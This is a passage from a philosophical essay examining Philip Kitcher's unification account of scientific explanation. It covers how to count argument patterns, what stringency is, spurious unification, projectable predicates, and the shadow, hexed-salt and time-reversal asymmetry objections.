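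In the pea cross, an offspring is rr only if both parents pass on r, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The remaining ¾ have at least one R and so have red flowers. In the mouse cross, the father can only pass on c, so the coat depends on which allele comes from the mother, and half the offspring should be albino. (Strictly, multiplying the two probabilities in the pea cross assumes that the parents' contributions are independent of each other. Kitcher's pattern does not list this as a premise.)

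The two derivations share only one premise, line 4, and reach different conclusions about different species. But both are instances of the same pattern, so together they add only one to the count of patterns, and a thousand more crosses of the same kind would not increase it further.

### What happens to laws

Mendel's pattern covers only traits that depend on a single gene with two alleles, one of them fully dominant. Kitcher follows it through three revisions. The first allows several genes and adds a second law, that offspring receive different genes independently of one another. Around 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan and other geneticists began to find that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. The second revision therefore replaces the law of independence with a schematic sentence that has a blank for the probability that a particular pair of genes will be inherited together.

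Line 4 was still a general law, but it has exceptions too. In meiotic drive, the offspring receive one of a parent's two alleles more than half the time. The last version therefore replaces the ½ in line 4 with another blank.

By this point, the pattern contains no general law about how organisms transmit genes. Geneticists still answer their questions in much the same way, by assigning alleles to individuals and calculating what their offspring should inherit. Kitcher concludes that a science may have no grand laws, and that its generality may lie in its patterns. This seems to me his best reason for counting patterns, because genetics came to explain more over a period when it had fewer and fewer laws to count.

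The D-N model assumes we already know which generalizations are laws, which left Hempel and Oppenheim with the problem of the gold and uranium sentences. Kitcher suggests starting from explanations instead, so that the laws a community accepts are the universal premises in the derivations it accepts as explanations. Whether the gold sentence is a law then depends on whether the best set of derivations ever uses it.

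An argument pattern can also grow when scientists derive one of its premises, which Kitcher calls explanation extension. Nineteenth-century chemists used a compound's formula and the atomic weights of its elements to explain why it always contains two elements in the same ratio by weight. Water is H₂O, hydrogen has an atomic weight of about 1 and oxygen of about 16, so the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen is 2 to 16, or 1 to 8. Later chemists derived the formula itself from rules about valence, the number of bonds that an atom of each element can form, and their successors derived those rules from the arrangement of electrons in atoms. Each stage left fewer kinds of fact unexplained, which is what Friedman wanted from unification.

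### From patterns to the explanatory store

Kitcher assumes that K, the set of accepted statements, is consistent and includes everything that follows from its members. He then needs five more definitions:

- A *systematization* of K is a set of derivations that derive some members of K from others. It is acceptable relative to K if every premise belongs to K and every step is deductively valid.
- A *generating set* for a systematization is a set of patterns such that every derivation in the systematization is an instance of at least one of them.
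- A generating set is *complete* if the systematization includes every acceptable derivation that is an instance of one of its patterns.
- The *basis* of a systematization is whichever of its complete generating sets does best by the criteria for unification.
- The *explanatory store*, E(K), is the acceptable systematization whose basis has the greatest unifying power.

A derivation is an acceptable explanation, relative to K, if it belongs to E(K). As in Friedman's account, nobody can tell whether a derivation is explanatory by looking at it alone.

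Completeness stops people from using a pattern selectively. Suppose someone accepts a derivation of Mars's path as an explanation and admits that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, but denies that the second derivation explains anything. Kitcher thinks this person's views about explanation are incoherent.

The requirement that every step be deductively valid is more controversial, because many scientific explanations involve probabilities. Mendel's pattern causes no trouble, since its conclusions about expected distributions do follow deductively. If we ask why one particular pea plant has red flowers, we can answer that it has at least one R allele, without mentioning the ¾. Quantum mechanics is harder to accommodate. Suppose each electron approaching a barrier has a probability of 0.9 of bouncing back and 0.1 of passing through. Physicists can derive these probabilities, but Kitcher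 denies that anyone can explain why one electron went through while another bounced back, since nothing distinguishes the two beforehand. He thinks we don't understand the likely outcome any better than the unlikely one. This conflicts with Railton's example of the decaying atom, where fitting the event into statistical laws was supposed to be enough for understanding.

### Unifying power

According to Kitcher, three factors determine the unifying power of a set of patterns. Unifying power increases with the number of conclusions we can derive and the stringency of the patterns, and it decreases with the number of patterns.

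Kitcher includes stringency as a criterion because any two arguments have some pattern in common if we describe them loosely enough. Without it, a single pattern that fitted every argument would count as the best unification. At the other extreme, a pattern can be so strict that only one derivation is an instance of it. Kitcher has no general theory of stringency, but he states two conditions for comparing the stringency of patterns with similar structure.

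Condition (T) applies to patterns with the same classification and compares them line by line. One line is tighter than another if it is nowhere looser and either allows a narrower range of fillings for some blank or has a fixed expression where the other has a blank. A pattern is more stringent than its rival if all its lines are at least as tight and at least one is tighter. For example, Mendel's pattern becomes more stringent if its filling instructions are changed to allow only plants as the individuals in the cross.

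Condition (R) applies when one pattern spells out reasoning that the other leaves open. Mendel's pattern requires only that line 5 follow from lines 3 and 4 by the principles of probability. We could require extra lines that list the four possible combinations of the parents' alleles and add up their probabilities. If these lines exclude some derivations the original pattern allowed, the new pattern is more stringent.

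To compare two whole sets of patterns, Kitcher uses condition (C). The first set has greater unifying power if it meets these requirements:

1. It yields every conclusion that the second set yields.
2. We can pair each of its patterns with a different pattern in the second set, and it is always at least as stringent as its partner.
3. It also does strictly better somewhere. Either the second set has a pattern left over, or one of the first set's patterns is more stringent than its partner, or the first set yields an extra conclusion.

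(The printed condition pairs off members of the sets of derivations, but it calls them patterns, so Kitcher presumably meant the sets of patterns.)

Suppose that K contains the expected results of 50 crosses, 30 between plants and 20 between animals, and that Mendel's pattern covers them all. Compare three ways of systematizing these results:

| System | Patterns | Number of patterns | Results derived |
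|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mendel's pattern | 1 | 50 |
| Cluttered | Mendel's pattern, and a pattern that derives a cross's expected result from earlier crosses of the same kind | 2 | 50 |
| Plants-only | Mendel's pattern, with only plants allowed as individuals | 1 | 30 |

(C) ranks the plain system above the cluttered one because both derive the same 50 results and Mendel's pattern is equally stringent in each, but the cluttered system has an extra pattern.

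But (C) does not rank the plain system against the plants-only system. The plain system derives 20 more results, but its pattern is less stringent by (T), so it fails the second requirement. The plants-only system fails the first. This is a problem because a geneticist who refuses to apply Mendel's reasoning to animals has surely unified less. Completeness was supposed to prevent such selective use, but here the filling instructions themselves restrict the pattern to plants, so the plants-only system is complete.

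Kitcher might answer that (C) only gives conditions under which one set is better, and that 20 extra results obviously outweigh a slightly tighter pattern. That may be right, but he gives no weights for the three factors. He accepts that for some possible K there may be no fact about which systematization is best, and expects comparisons between actual scientific systems will seldom require such trade-offs.

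(C) also doesn't produce a score. It doesn't use the numbers 50 and 30, only the fact that all the plants-only results are among the others. A set of patterns that yields a thousand conclusions does not outrank one that yields ten if any of the ten is missing from the thousand. So Kitcher's conditions can, at most, rank some systems against each other.

The ordering is audience-independent, but people still supply K and the language used to state K and write the filling instructions. They do not supply the record of evidence that Friedman's measure needed.

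### Where causes come from

Kitcher writes that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". On his account, we believe that a tower's height causes the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because our best systematization derives the length from the height. Many philosophers would disagree and say that a derivation explains an event if it identifies the event's causes, whether or not it also unifies our beliefs.

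His main argument is about how we know causes. David Hume had questioned whether we ever observe one thing causing another, and Kitcher finds it implausible that a small child could do so. If we infer causes instead, anyone who defines explanation in terms of causes should tell us what we infer them from. Salmon proposed controlled experiments, in which we compare cases where a suspected cause is present with similar cases where it is absent. But any two groups that differ in the suspected cause will also differ in many other ways. An experimenter has to decide which of these differences matter, and in practice relies on existing causal knowledge to do so. Controlled experiments can therefore extend our causal knowledge, but they can't be its original source.

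Kitcher's alternative begins with a story that he admits is fanciful and oversimplified. Our remote ancestors had a stock of unconnected beliefs. When they tried to systematize them, they came to see some phenomena as depending on others, and they introduced causal words to describe the dependence. Their children picked up this picture, sometimes from explicit instruction and sometimes just by learning to talk. Later generations revised their beliefs, language and patterns of argument, and passed on the results.

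Kitcher's account can explain how everybody knows that fire causes burns, even though hardly anyone could state an argument pattern, let alone compare the unifying power of two systematizations. On his account, individuals don't need to make the comparison because they inherit its results from their community. He thinks scientists themselves often follow the rule of deriving the most from the fewest patterns without stating it.

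Kitcher's argument against Salmon is stronger than his own account of where causal knowledge comes from. We need some causal knowledge to design experiments, but this doesn't show that the earliest causal knowledge came from unifying beliefs. To show that, Kitcher would have to trace our present picture of causes back through a series of justified changes to some primitive starting point, and he says he is in no position to complete such a large task.

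### From acceptable to correct explanation

So far, the account covers only which explanations are acceptable to people who believe K. Communities with false beliefs have explanatory stores too, so eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could have had acceptable explanations of fire. Hempel and Oppenheim avoided this result by requiring true premises. Kitcher turns to correct explanation only in his last section.

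Kitcher rejects the obvious solution, which is to let K be the set of all true statements, so that the correct explanations are the members of E(K). He has two reasons. First, the true statements would have to be in some particular language, and different languages might give different results. Second, the set would include all the truths about what causes what and what explains what, so we could look up the correct explanations in it without needing the theory of unification.

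We could remove the second problem by leaving out every statement about causes and explanations. But then the account faces an objection from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what happens if the world isn't unified. If nature has many unrelated basic causes, the derivations that best unify the remaining truths might not mention the real cause of some event. Kitcher holds that every cause of an event is relevant to explaining it, and that only factors in the best systematization are relevant to explaining anything. He therefore has to deny that the best systematization could leave out a cause, although this seems possible.

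Kitcher rejects the idea that there are truths about causes independent of our search for order. He imagines science as an endless sequence of practices, each with its own language, beliefs and explanatory store, that always changes according to rational principles. A correct explanation is a derivation that belongs to the store in the limit of this process. He defines truth in the same way, as what belongs to the body of belief in the limit. No cause could be missing from the final store, because being a cause depends on having a place in it.

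This does not guarantee that the world is orderly. Scientists following the same principles could end up with a great many patterns in a messy world but would need only a few in a more orderly one.

One of the rational principles is to change beliefs or language when this increases unification, but only if there are no strong unanswered arguments against the change. On Kitcher's reading, Darwin met this condition because he showed how much evolution would unify and also answered the main objections to it. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift unified a great deal of geology and biogeography, but it failed the condition because geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had a seemingly compelling argument that continents cannot move. So even on Kitcher's account, scientists can reasonably reject the most unified theory available, as geologists did then, although Wegener turned out to be right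 that continents move.

The definition uses rational principles to say what is correct, which would be circular if those principles already relied on correctness. Kitcher replies that the principles refer only to what scientists accept at each stage, though he concedes that he has not stated all of them.

His answer to Lewis is consistent, but it requires accepting a strong claim, that no event could have a cause that even ideal inquiry would miss. It also makes the definition depend on people again, because somebody has to specify the principles of Kitcher's ideal history of science, just as somebody has to specify the abilities of Hu's ideal scientists. Nobody can inspect the end of that history, so in practice a measure based on his account has to start from what some actual community believes, and it can identify only the explanations that are acceptable to that community.

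## The problem of counting patterns, 1981 to 2007

Friedman counted laws, but he couldn't tell one law from several without looking at the evidence for each. Kitcher counts patterns instead, and has a similar problem because one derivation can be an instance of many different patterns, even though patterns seem easier to count because their lines, blanks and filling instructions are all written down. Someone who writes the filling instructions cleverly may also get a good score from patterns that explain nothing, which is called spurious unification.

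### Deriving each fact from itself

In 1981 Kitcher noticed that the two-line pattern "α, therefore α" by itself yields every statement in K, the set of accepted statements. Each inference is valid, and its premise belongs to K. But the pattern does badly on stringency, because any accepted statement can replace α.

But we can make the pattern as strict as we like. In the example of the 50 crosses, we could require α to be one of the 50 expected results that Mendel's pattern yields. The new pattern derives the same 50 results, each from itself. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011), which includes a revised version of Gijsbers's 2007 article on unification, explains why this pattern seems at least as stringent as the original. The new pattern allows exactly 50 fillings, while Mendel's must allow at least 50, since each result needs a different one. If we replace every pattern in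 the best systematization this way, we get a rival with the same number of patterns and the same conclusions, in which every fact explains only itself.

One can question this comparison of stringency because Kitcher's condition (T) covers only patterns with the same classification, and Mendel's pattern has four premises where its rival has one. If Mendel's pattern counted as more stringent because it demands six lines of the right kind, we could improve any pattern by padding it. Kitcher also needs the self-derivations to rank lower, not merely to be incomparable, because he defines E(K) as the systematization that ranks highest.

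Kitcher's answer in 1981 was a rule about filling instructions. Suppose we relax a pattern's instructions so that any expression of the right grammatical category can go in each blank. If the relaxed pattern would let us derive any sentence, the original pattern gives only spurious unification. His reason is that the nonlogical words in such a pattern are "idling". They put no limit on what we can derive, so any limit comes from the filling instructions.

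The pattern "α, therefore α" fails this test however tight its instructions are. So does Kitcher's example "God wills that F, therefore F", which Baron and Norton (2021), in *Metaphysical Explanation*, treat as the standard case of spurious unification. Mendel's pattern passes because its last line is about the expected traits of offspring however we fill in the blanks.

Gijsbers argues that the rule is both too strong and too weak. He observes that it excludes exactly those patterns whose last line is a single blank, including one of the simplest patterns in logic (α; if α then β; therefore β). Yet derivations of this form can explain things. For example, Gijsbers thinks it is a good explanation of why a rose is red that John planted it and John plants only red roses, even though the pattern specifies only the logical form.

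Kitcher could reply that his rule excludes patterns, not derivations. The derivation about the rose is also an instance of a stricter pattern: "y planted x; y plants only things whose colour is C; therefore the colour of x is C". This pattern passes the test because its last line contains the word "colour".

Gijsbers also argues, more generally, that the explanatory store has to allow logical inference but has no good way to do so. If we can explain two facts, we can surely explain their conjunction, and he thinks the same goes for anything else that follows from facts we can explain. We could add each valid form of inference as a separate pattern, but there are infinitely many, and the rule would reject some of them. We could add one pattern that derives whatever follows from statements already explained, but the rule excludes it because its last line is a single blank. Or we could allow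 logical inferences without counting them as patterns. The best score would then go to a systematization that used only logical inferences, and it could derive every statement from itself, since "α, therefore α" is a logical inference.

This argument depends on its first assumption, which Kitcher could reject. Nothing in his definitions requires the explanatory store to derive everything that follows from its conclusions.

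The rule is much harder to defend against the charge that it is too weak. The pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes, because however far we relax the filling instructions, we can only derive sentences about things being bigger than the moon. But each of its instances derives a fact from itself.

We can do the same with Mendel's pattern by using its last line as both premise and conclusion: "The expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E, therefore the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E." Mendel's own filling instructions are enough, without a special list of fillings, because an acceptable derivation has to start from a statement in K, and K already contains the results of the 50 crosses. So the rule, as Kitcher worded it, does not exclude self-derivation. Gijsbers points out that Kitcher's 1989 account is just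 as vulnerable, although Kitcher doesn't discuss the problem there.

Baron and Norton nevertheless hold that stringency keeps self-derivations out of the explanatory store. They consider the objection that someone could tighten the filling instructions, and in a note to *Metaphysical Explanation* they repeat Kitcher's answer that the nonlogical words would then be idle. But in the pattern about the moon those words aren't idle in Kitcher's sense, because they limit what we can derive.

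Baron and Norton admit it is hard to say exactly how genuine unification differs from spurious unification. They suggest that when unification is genuine, the conclusions that fall under a pattern are relevantly similar, and the pattern reflects that similarity. This suggestion doesn't help with the 50 crosses either. Mendel's pattern and its self-deriving rival have the same conclusions, so the similarity is the same in both cases, and both patterns contain the words those conclusions share.

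Gijsbers thinks a unificationist can escape the problem by counting premises as well as patterns, as Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert did in the 1990s, because 50 self-derivations need 50 premises. But that gives up Kitcher's idea that we only need to minimize the number of patterns.

### When the criteria conflict

Even if we set self-derivation aside, Kitcher's three criteria don't always agree on how many patterns are best. Suppose we split Mendel's pattern into one version for plants and another for animals. Together they yield the same 50 results. Each is more stringent than the original because it allows a narrower range of individuals, but there are now two patterns instead of one.

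Kitcher's condition (C) doesn't rank the original pattern against the split version. The original is one pattern instead of two, but it is less stringent than either half, and Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh the number of patterns against their stringency. Most geneticists would presumably say that one pattern covers both plants and animals, but a preference for it doesn't follow from (C).

Kitcher hoped that such conflicts would not matter, because we could always find something better than either rival. He states this hope as a principle, which he labels (O) for optimism. Take any two sets of patterns, U and U′. According to (O), there is a third set, U*, that does at least as well as both of them in every respect:

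- We can pair each pattern in U* with a different pattern in U, and also with a different pattern in U′, so U* has no more patterns than either.
- Each pattern in U* is at least as stringent as both of its partners.
- U* yields every conclusion that U yields and every conclusion that U′ yields.

If (O) were true, we would never have to weigh one merit against another, because we could reject both rivals and look for the set that combines their merits. But Kitcher says he does not know whether (O), "or some useful restriction of it", is true.

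The split version of Mendel's pattern suggests that (O) is false. U* could have only one pattern, because the original system has only one, and that pattern would have to be at least as stringent as either the plant version or the animal version. By condition (T), it could then allow only plants or only animals as individuals. But it would also have to yield all 50 results, which neither restriction allows. Condition (R) doesn't help, because it makes a pattern more stringent only by excluding some derivations that the looser pattern allows. Tightening a pattern under either condition never adds a conclusion, so (O) needs another notion of stringency. Kitcher himself says that (T) and (R) are not a complete account. He also sees that (T) might favour one pattern and (R) another. He hopes that a third pattern will combine their merits in that case too, but adds that this may be too optimistic.

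Restricting (O) to beliefs that scientists have actually held wouldn't be enough, since we can split almost any real pattern in this way. Kitcher has a better reply, which is that scientists don't have to rank every possible set of patterns. Under his principle for choosing an explanatory store, we compare proposed systematizations and prefer the one with greater unifying power, and nobody has seriously proposed splitting Mendel's pattern. That may be enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but not for a measure of understanding, which people might apply to systematizations that no scientist would think of proposing.

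### Two patterns disguised as one

Someone could also reduce the number of patterns by cheating. Kitcher imagines a person who swaps one of our accepted explanations for a deviant one and keeps everything else the same. This person seems to need an extra pattern for the deviant derivation. They also have to doctor the old pattern to exclude the accepted explanation, because completeness requires a systematization to include every acceptable instance of its patterns. But they could keep adjusting the lines and filling instructions until a single contrived pattern covered exactly the derivations they wanted. Kitcher asks whether this makes his principles "toothless".

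We can use the same trick to join any two branches of science. Take Mendel's pattern and the chemists' pattern that derives a compound's ratio by weight from its formula. Let the "makeup" of a thing be the parents' alleles and their effects if the thing is a cross, and its formula and atomic weights if it is a compound. Let its "profile" be the expected distribution of traits if it is a cross, and the ratio by weight if it is a compound. We now need only one pattern:

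1. The makeup of x is M.
2. Anything with makeup M has profile P.
3. Therefore, x has profile P.

This pattern covers peas, mice and water. If we keep extending the two definitions, it will cover everything else that science explains, and there will be only one pattern. But nobody will understand peas or water any better as a result.

Kitcher's stringency conditions don't solve this problem. (C) doesn't rank the fused pattern against the two it replaces, but it doesn't rank Mendel's pattern against its plant and animal halves either. We need some other reason to count a pattern covering peas and mice as one pattern and a pattern covering peas and water as two.

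Kitcher requires every predicate in a pattern to be projectable, including those in its filling instructions and classification. A predicate is projectable if observing some of the things it applies to can support a conclusion about the rest. If a pattern breaks this requirement, we have to divide it into simpler patterns that meet it and count those instead.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that not every predicate is projectable. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalizations disagree about emeralds not examined before the chosen date, which everybody expects to be green.

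Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words are basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss the word. Suppose a community's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the two colours swapped. This community would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before the date, and bleen otherwise", which mentions a date. Goodman concluded that "green" is projectable because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions.

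"Makeup" and "profile" fail for a similar reason. Kitcher argues that if two predicates are unrelated, observing things that satisfy the first doesn't support a generalization about everything that satisfies either. Growing thousands of peas gives us no evidence about water, so the fused pattern counts as two. But geneticists do treat results with peas as some evidence about other organisms, so Mendel's pattern can count as one.

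This seems a good answer to the fused pattern, but it does not help with self-derivation. The self-deriving version of Mendel's pattern contains only words from the last line of Mendel's, so if his predicates are projectable, the self-deriving version's are too.

### Whose predicates?

Kitcher requires the predicates to be projectable in the language in which K is stated, and says that a shared language sets the standard for what is artificial. But scientists sometimes change their language. Before Maxwell, they saw nothing in common between light and electricity or magnetism. Maxwell brought them under one predicate, "transverse wave propagated with velocity c". Physicists already accepted predicates of this kind as projectable, but had not applied them so widely. A pattern that covered both optics and electromagnetism would have looked like two patterns until Maxwell made this change.

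This creates a problem for Kitcher. If changing the language can increase unification, someone could propose a language in which "makeup" and "profile" are projectable, and the fused pattern would count as one again. But Kitcher requires that no strong argument against a change of language be left unanswered, and this condition applies here too. A reformer would have to answer the argument that peas are not evidence about water. That would mean changing our views about what is evidence for what, and many of our other beliefs with them. Kitcher expects at least some of these changes to conflict with arguments we have good reason to accept. Maxwell faced no such arguments, because his contemporaries had merely failed to see a connection.

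Kitcher calls this solution tentative. It makes arbitrary fusions of patterns hard to defend, but only by appealing to how the community draws inferences. A community that draws inferences differently might have different projectable predicates and so count a different number of patterns. Kitcher defines correct projectability, like truth, by the limit of rational inquiry, but in practice we still have to use the predicates some actual community accepts.

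A count of symbols, like a count of patterns, depends on the language used. Scorzato (2016) points out in *A simple model of scientific progress* that we can write all the fundamental equations of physics as Ξ = 0 if we choose a suitable notation.

### The obsessive unifier

This raises the worry that a community intent on unifying its beliefs might impose patterns on a world that does not have them. Kitcher calls someone who does this an obsessive unifier. His main reply in 1989 was to deny that there are truths about causes independent of our search for order.

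Kitcher gave a more practical answer in 1995, quoted in Roland's *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (2008). He argued that scientists can recognize that they need many patterns to cover all the phenomena, because the premises of any single pattern would not be true everywhere. This is a reasonable answer to somebody who wants to explain every inherited trait with Mendel's original pattern, because the facts about linked genes rule that out.

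Roland doubts that scientists would always be able to tell. His example starts from a pattern about common descent, which has four premises: two groups of organisms are descended from a common ancestor, the ancestor's group had a certain trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened to change it. The conclusion is that members of both groups have the trait. Roland then puts "God willed that" in front of each premise and adds the premise that whatever God wills is the case, and the conclusion still follows.

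We can do this to every pattern in science. The number of patterns and the conclusions stay the same. Every way of filling in an old pattern gives a way of filling in the new one, and vice versa, so Roland counts the two sets as equally stringent. The new set may even be more unified, because all its patterns now share a common form. Kitcher said in 1981 that patterns unify more if they share a common core. The patterns in Roland's example share a shell instead, but he argues that if similarity of form is what matters, a shared shell seems to unify better than a shared core, and that preferring cores is at best unmotivated.

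Roland argues that Kitcher cannot give the obvious reply, that God contributes nothing to the explanation in these derivations, without arguing in a circle. On Kitcher's account, we decide what contributes to an explanation by looking at the patterns we accept, but the dispute is about which patterns to accept. Roland recommends that Kitcher give up his view of causes and accept that the world has a causal order that does not depend on how we unify our beliefs.

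Kitcher could make two other replies. The first is that the premises of an acceptable explanation must belong to K, and biologists do not accept as part of their science that God willed some trait to be heritable. Roland sets this requirement aside because, as Kitcher allows, science can also advance by accepting new premises. The requirement excludes the theological patterns for now, but only by relying on what the community already believes.

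The other reply is that anyone who accepts the theological premises is also committed to the ordinary ones, which follow from them. That person can therefore use the ordinary derivation too, and it reaches the same conclusion from fewer and shorter premises. Kitcher himself appeals in 1989 to a principle of simplifying derivations by removing redundant premises. We can apply it here without judging what explains what, by counting the premises or the symbols. But this would add length as a criterion alongside his original three.

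### Gaps in the measure and inputs from people

Self-derivation doesn't make Kitcher's measure depend on its audience. A pattern that derives each fact from itself gets the same undeserved score whoever reads it. The missing weights make the measure less precise, but where (C) leaves two systematizations unranked, it leaves them unranked for everyone. Somebody could fill these gaps by choosing weights for the three criteria. The score would then partly reflect that person's choice, but it would still be the same for every reader.

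Kitcher's measure requires projectable predicates, but his definition still doesn't mention a reader, so the measure is audience-independent in the strict sense. It may not meet the weaker demand that the verdict be the same for everyone. Two communities could agree on every observation so far and still count different numbers of patterns in the same derivations, because they generalize with different predicates. A computer could check without human input that each derivation is valid and fits its pattern, but to count the patterns it would also need a list of the predicates the community is willing to project.

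## Asymmetry and irrelevance, from 1989 on

Kitcher's measure also has to distinguish derivations that explain from those that don't. The D-N model failed to do this in two ways. Sometimes valid derivations run in both directions but only one explains (the asymmetry problem), and sometimes a valid derivation cites a true generalization that has nothing to do with why its conclusion holds (the irrelevance problem). Many philosophers solve both problems by requiring explanations to cite causes. Kitcher can't, because he thinks causation derives from explanation, so he has to solve them using unification alone.

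### The tower and the salt

In the 1960s the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger illustrated the asymmetry problem with the Empire State Building. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, add numbers to his example. The building is 1,454 feet tall, and when the sun is 60° above the horizon its shadow is 839.5 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so the height H, the length of the shadow M and the angle of the sun θ are related by

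tan θ = H / M

This allows two derivations:

- From H = 1,454 and θ = 60°, we get M = 1,454 / tan 60° = 839.5.
- From M = 839.5 and θ = 60°, we get H = 839.5 × tan 60° = 1,454.

Both derivations are valid and start from a law and true conditions, so the D-N model counts both as explanations. But while the building's height of 1,454 feet explains why its shadow is 839.5 feet long, the shadow's length does not explain the height.

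The standard example of irrelevance comes from Henry Kyburg, and Wesley Salmon made it well known. A magician "hexes" some table salt by casting a spell over it, then puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, because all salt does. The facts that this sample was hexed and was put in water therefore let us deduce that it dissolved, even though the spell had nothing to do with it.

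Bas van Fraassen argued that the direction of explanation depends on the context of the question. Suppose a man built a tower so that its shadow would reach a particular spot at a particular time of day. If we ask why the tower is so tall, the length of the shadow seems a good answer. If van Fraassen were right, the direction would depend on who was asking, and a measure defined without reference to any reader could not capture it. Kitcher replies that the builder's plan explains the height, and that mentioning the shadow helps only because it tells us about the plan. Deriving the height from the actual shadow and the laws of optics is a different argument, and it still does not explain the height.

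### Kitcher's answer for the tower

Kitcher needs to show that the derivation from the shadow does not belong to E(K), the set of derivations that best unifies what the community accepts. He does this by imagining a rival systematization that includes it.

We normally explain the size of an object by saying how it came to be that size. For a tower, we start from the designer's intentions, infer its dimensions when it was built, and add that nothing has changed it much since. Organisms, stars and mountain ranges have more complicated histories, but Kitcher thinks the same general pattern covers them too. He calls it the origin-and-development pattern. The derivation from the shadow belongs to a different pattern, the shadow pattern, and the rival systematization has two options:

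1. It can keep the origin-and-development pattern and add the shadow pattern. It then derives the same conclusions with one more pattern than it needs.
2. It can use the shadow pattern instead of the origin-and-development pattern. It then derives fewer conclusions, because an object in the dark casts no shadow.

The first option loses under condition (C), as the cluttered system of genetic crosses did. The second may be unranked under (C), as the plants-only system was because its pattern was more stringent. Khalifa and colleagues say that the shadow pattern does not appear to be more stringent. But the shadow pattern contains a fixed equation with blanks only for an object and three numbers, while the origin-and-development pattern has to cover both architects and mountains. Kitcher therefore has to rely on the judgement that losing so many conclusions matters more than a gain in stringency.

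Kitcher also sees that a critic can make the shadow pattern cover more. A tower in the dark would cast a shadow of a certain length if somebody lit it from a certain angle. This is a disposition of the tower, and we can derive the tower's height from it. To cover everything, the critic needs further dispositions:

- Transparent glass would cast a shadow if somebody coated it with something opaque.
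- A lamp would cast a shadow if somebody blocked its own light.
- A galaxy would cast a shadow on some hypothetical surface big enough to catch it.
- The lining of an embryo's gut would cast a shadow if somebody unrolled it and shone a light on it.
- A DNA molecule would leave a pattern on a special surface if somebody coated and irradiated it.

All these derivations share a premise whose predicate joins many unrelated dispositions with "or". Kitcher says that no such predicate is projectable, so the dispositional-shadow pattern is really many patterns.

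A critic could answer with a simpler disposition, that of giving a certain reading if measured correctly. Everything with a size has this disposition, and scientists often generalize about measurements. Kitcher would presumably say that measuring a galaxy has little in common with measuring a molecule. But a skyscraper and an embryo also reach their present size in quite different ways, so it isn't obvious why their histories belong to one pattern while their measurements belong to several.

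Gijsbers also worries that statements about dispositions may bring causal information into K before anyone has unified anything. Such statements describe what would happen under certain conditions, which makes them close to statements about causes or laws. Kitcher could exclude them from K, but that would make the shadow pattern even weaker, and Gijsbers points out that ordinary scientific claims may include them. For instance, saying that an electron has a certain mass seems to imply how it would accelerate if a force acted on it.

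Kitcher concludes from the tower case that explanations derive less fundamental properties from more fundamental ones, and that the more fundamental properties are those from which we can derive a wider range of things. He applies this to a problem for Salmon's causal theory, which must explain why crossing shadows do not interact. If we explained a shadow's changes by the other shadows it meets, we could not explain a shadow on its own. A pattern that derives shadows from the objects that cast them covers both cases.

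### The same answer for the salt

Chemists derive the fact that salt dissolves from the molecular composition of salt and water and from how chemical bonds form and break. Their pattern covers both hexed and unhexed salt. Somebody who wants to include the spell can either add a hexing pattern, which is superfluous, or replace the chemists' pattern and leave unhexed salt unexplained. They could try to avoid this choice with the predicate "is either hexed, or is unhexed and made of sodium chloride", but this is no more projectable than Goodman's "grue".

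Kitcher then considers a harder version. A magician could cast a spell on any salt, so all salt is hexable even though not all of it is hexed. "Hexable salt dissolves in water" therefore covers as many cases as "salt dissolves in water". We could derive the claim about hexable salt by first deriving that all salt dissolves, but then the step that mentions hexability is unnecessary. Or we could insert "hexable" throughout chemistry, where it would make no difference. Kitcher rejects both options on the principle that derivations should be simplified, which also counts against Roland's patterns about what God wills.

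All these arguments compare E(K) with only a few rivals. Kitcher admits that someone might find a more radical reorganization of our beliefs that includes the unwanted derivation and unifies them just as well. If so, he says, his account implies that we were wrong to think the derivation did not explain. His position is consistent, but he has shown only that the obvious ways of including the derivation make our beliefs less unified, not that the shadow could never explain the tower.

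### Running the derivation backwards

Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that no such comparison can solve the problem, because unification intrinsically cannot account for the direction of explanation. One of his examples, as Khalifa and colleagues describe it, is a closed system of particles that obey Newton's laws. From a complete description of the system at one time, we can derive its state at any later time. Newtonian mechanics is a prime example of unification, so these derivations should count as explanations. But the same laws also let us derive earlier states from later ones.

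A ball thrown straight up gives a simple illustration. Suppose it leaves the ground at 20 metres per second, ignore the air, and let gravity take 10 metres per second off its upward speed every second. After one second its speed is 20 − 10 = 10, and its height in metres is

20 × 1 − ½ × 10 × 1² = 15

Now start from the later state, in which the ball is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second. One second earlier its speed was 10 + 10 = 20, and its height was

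15 − 10 × 1 − ½ × 10 × 1² = 0

The second calculation is as good as the first, but the ball is 15 metres up because somebody threw it at 20 metres per second, not the other way round.

Gijsbers turns this into what he calls the end-and-regression pattern, a direct rival to the origin-and-development pattern. It derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through on the way. For example, we can derive the tower's height when it was new from its present height and the fact that nothing has changed it. The shadow pattern lost because it could not cover everything. The end-and-regression pattern covers as much as the original if the fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time and we have all the relevant information. The only differences are that the original cannot derive an object's first state and the rival cannot derive its last, and Gijsbers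 says these cancel out.

This objection seems right. Strictly, (C) does not count the two patterns as tied, because each yields a conclusion that the other lacks, but the objection requires only that neither rank above the other. A third pattern may do better than both. If its filling instructions let the two times come in either order, it yields every state of the ball, including the first and the last. It is less stringent than the other two, so (C) does not rank it against them either. But Newton's laws give us no reason to prefer the stricter patterns.

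### Entropy and the direction of explanation

In *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding* (2011), Mulnix defends Kitcher with two arguments from Todd Jones's *How the unification theory of explanation escapes asymmetry problems* (1995).

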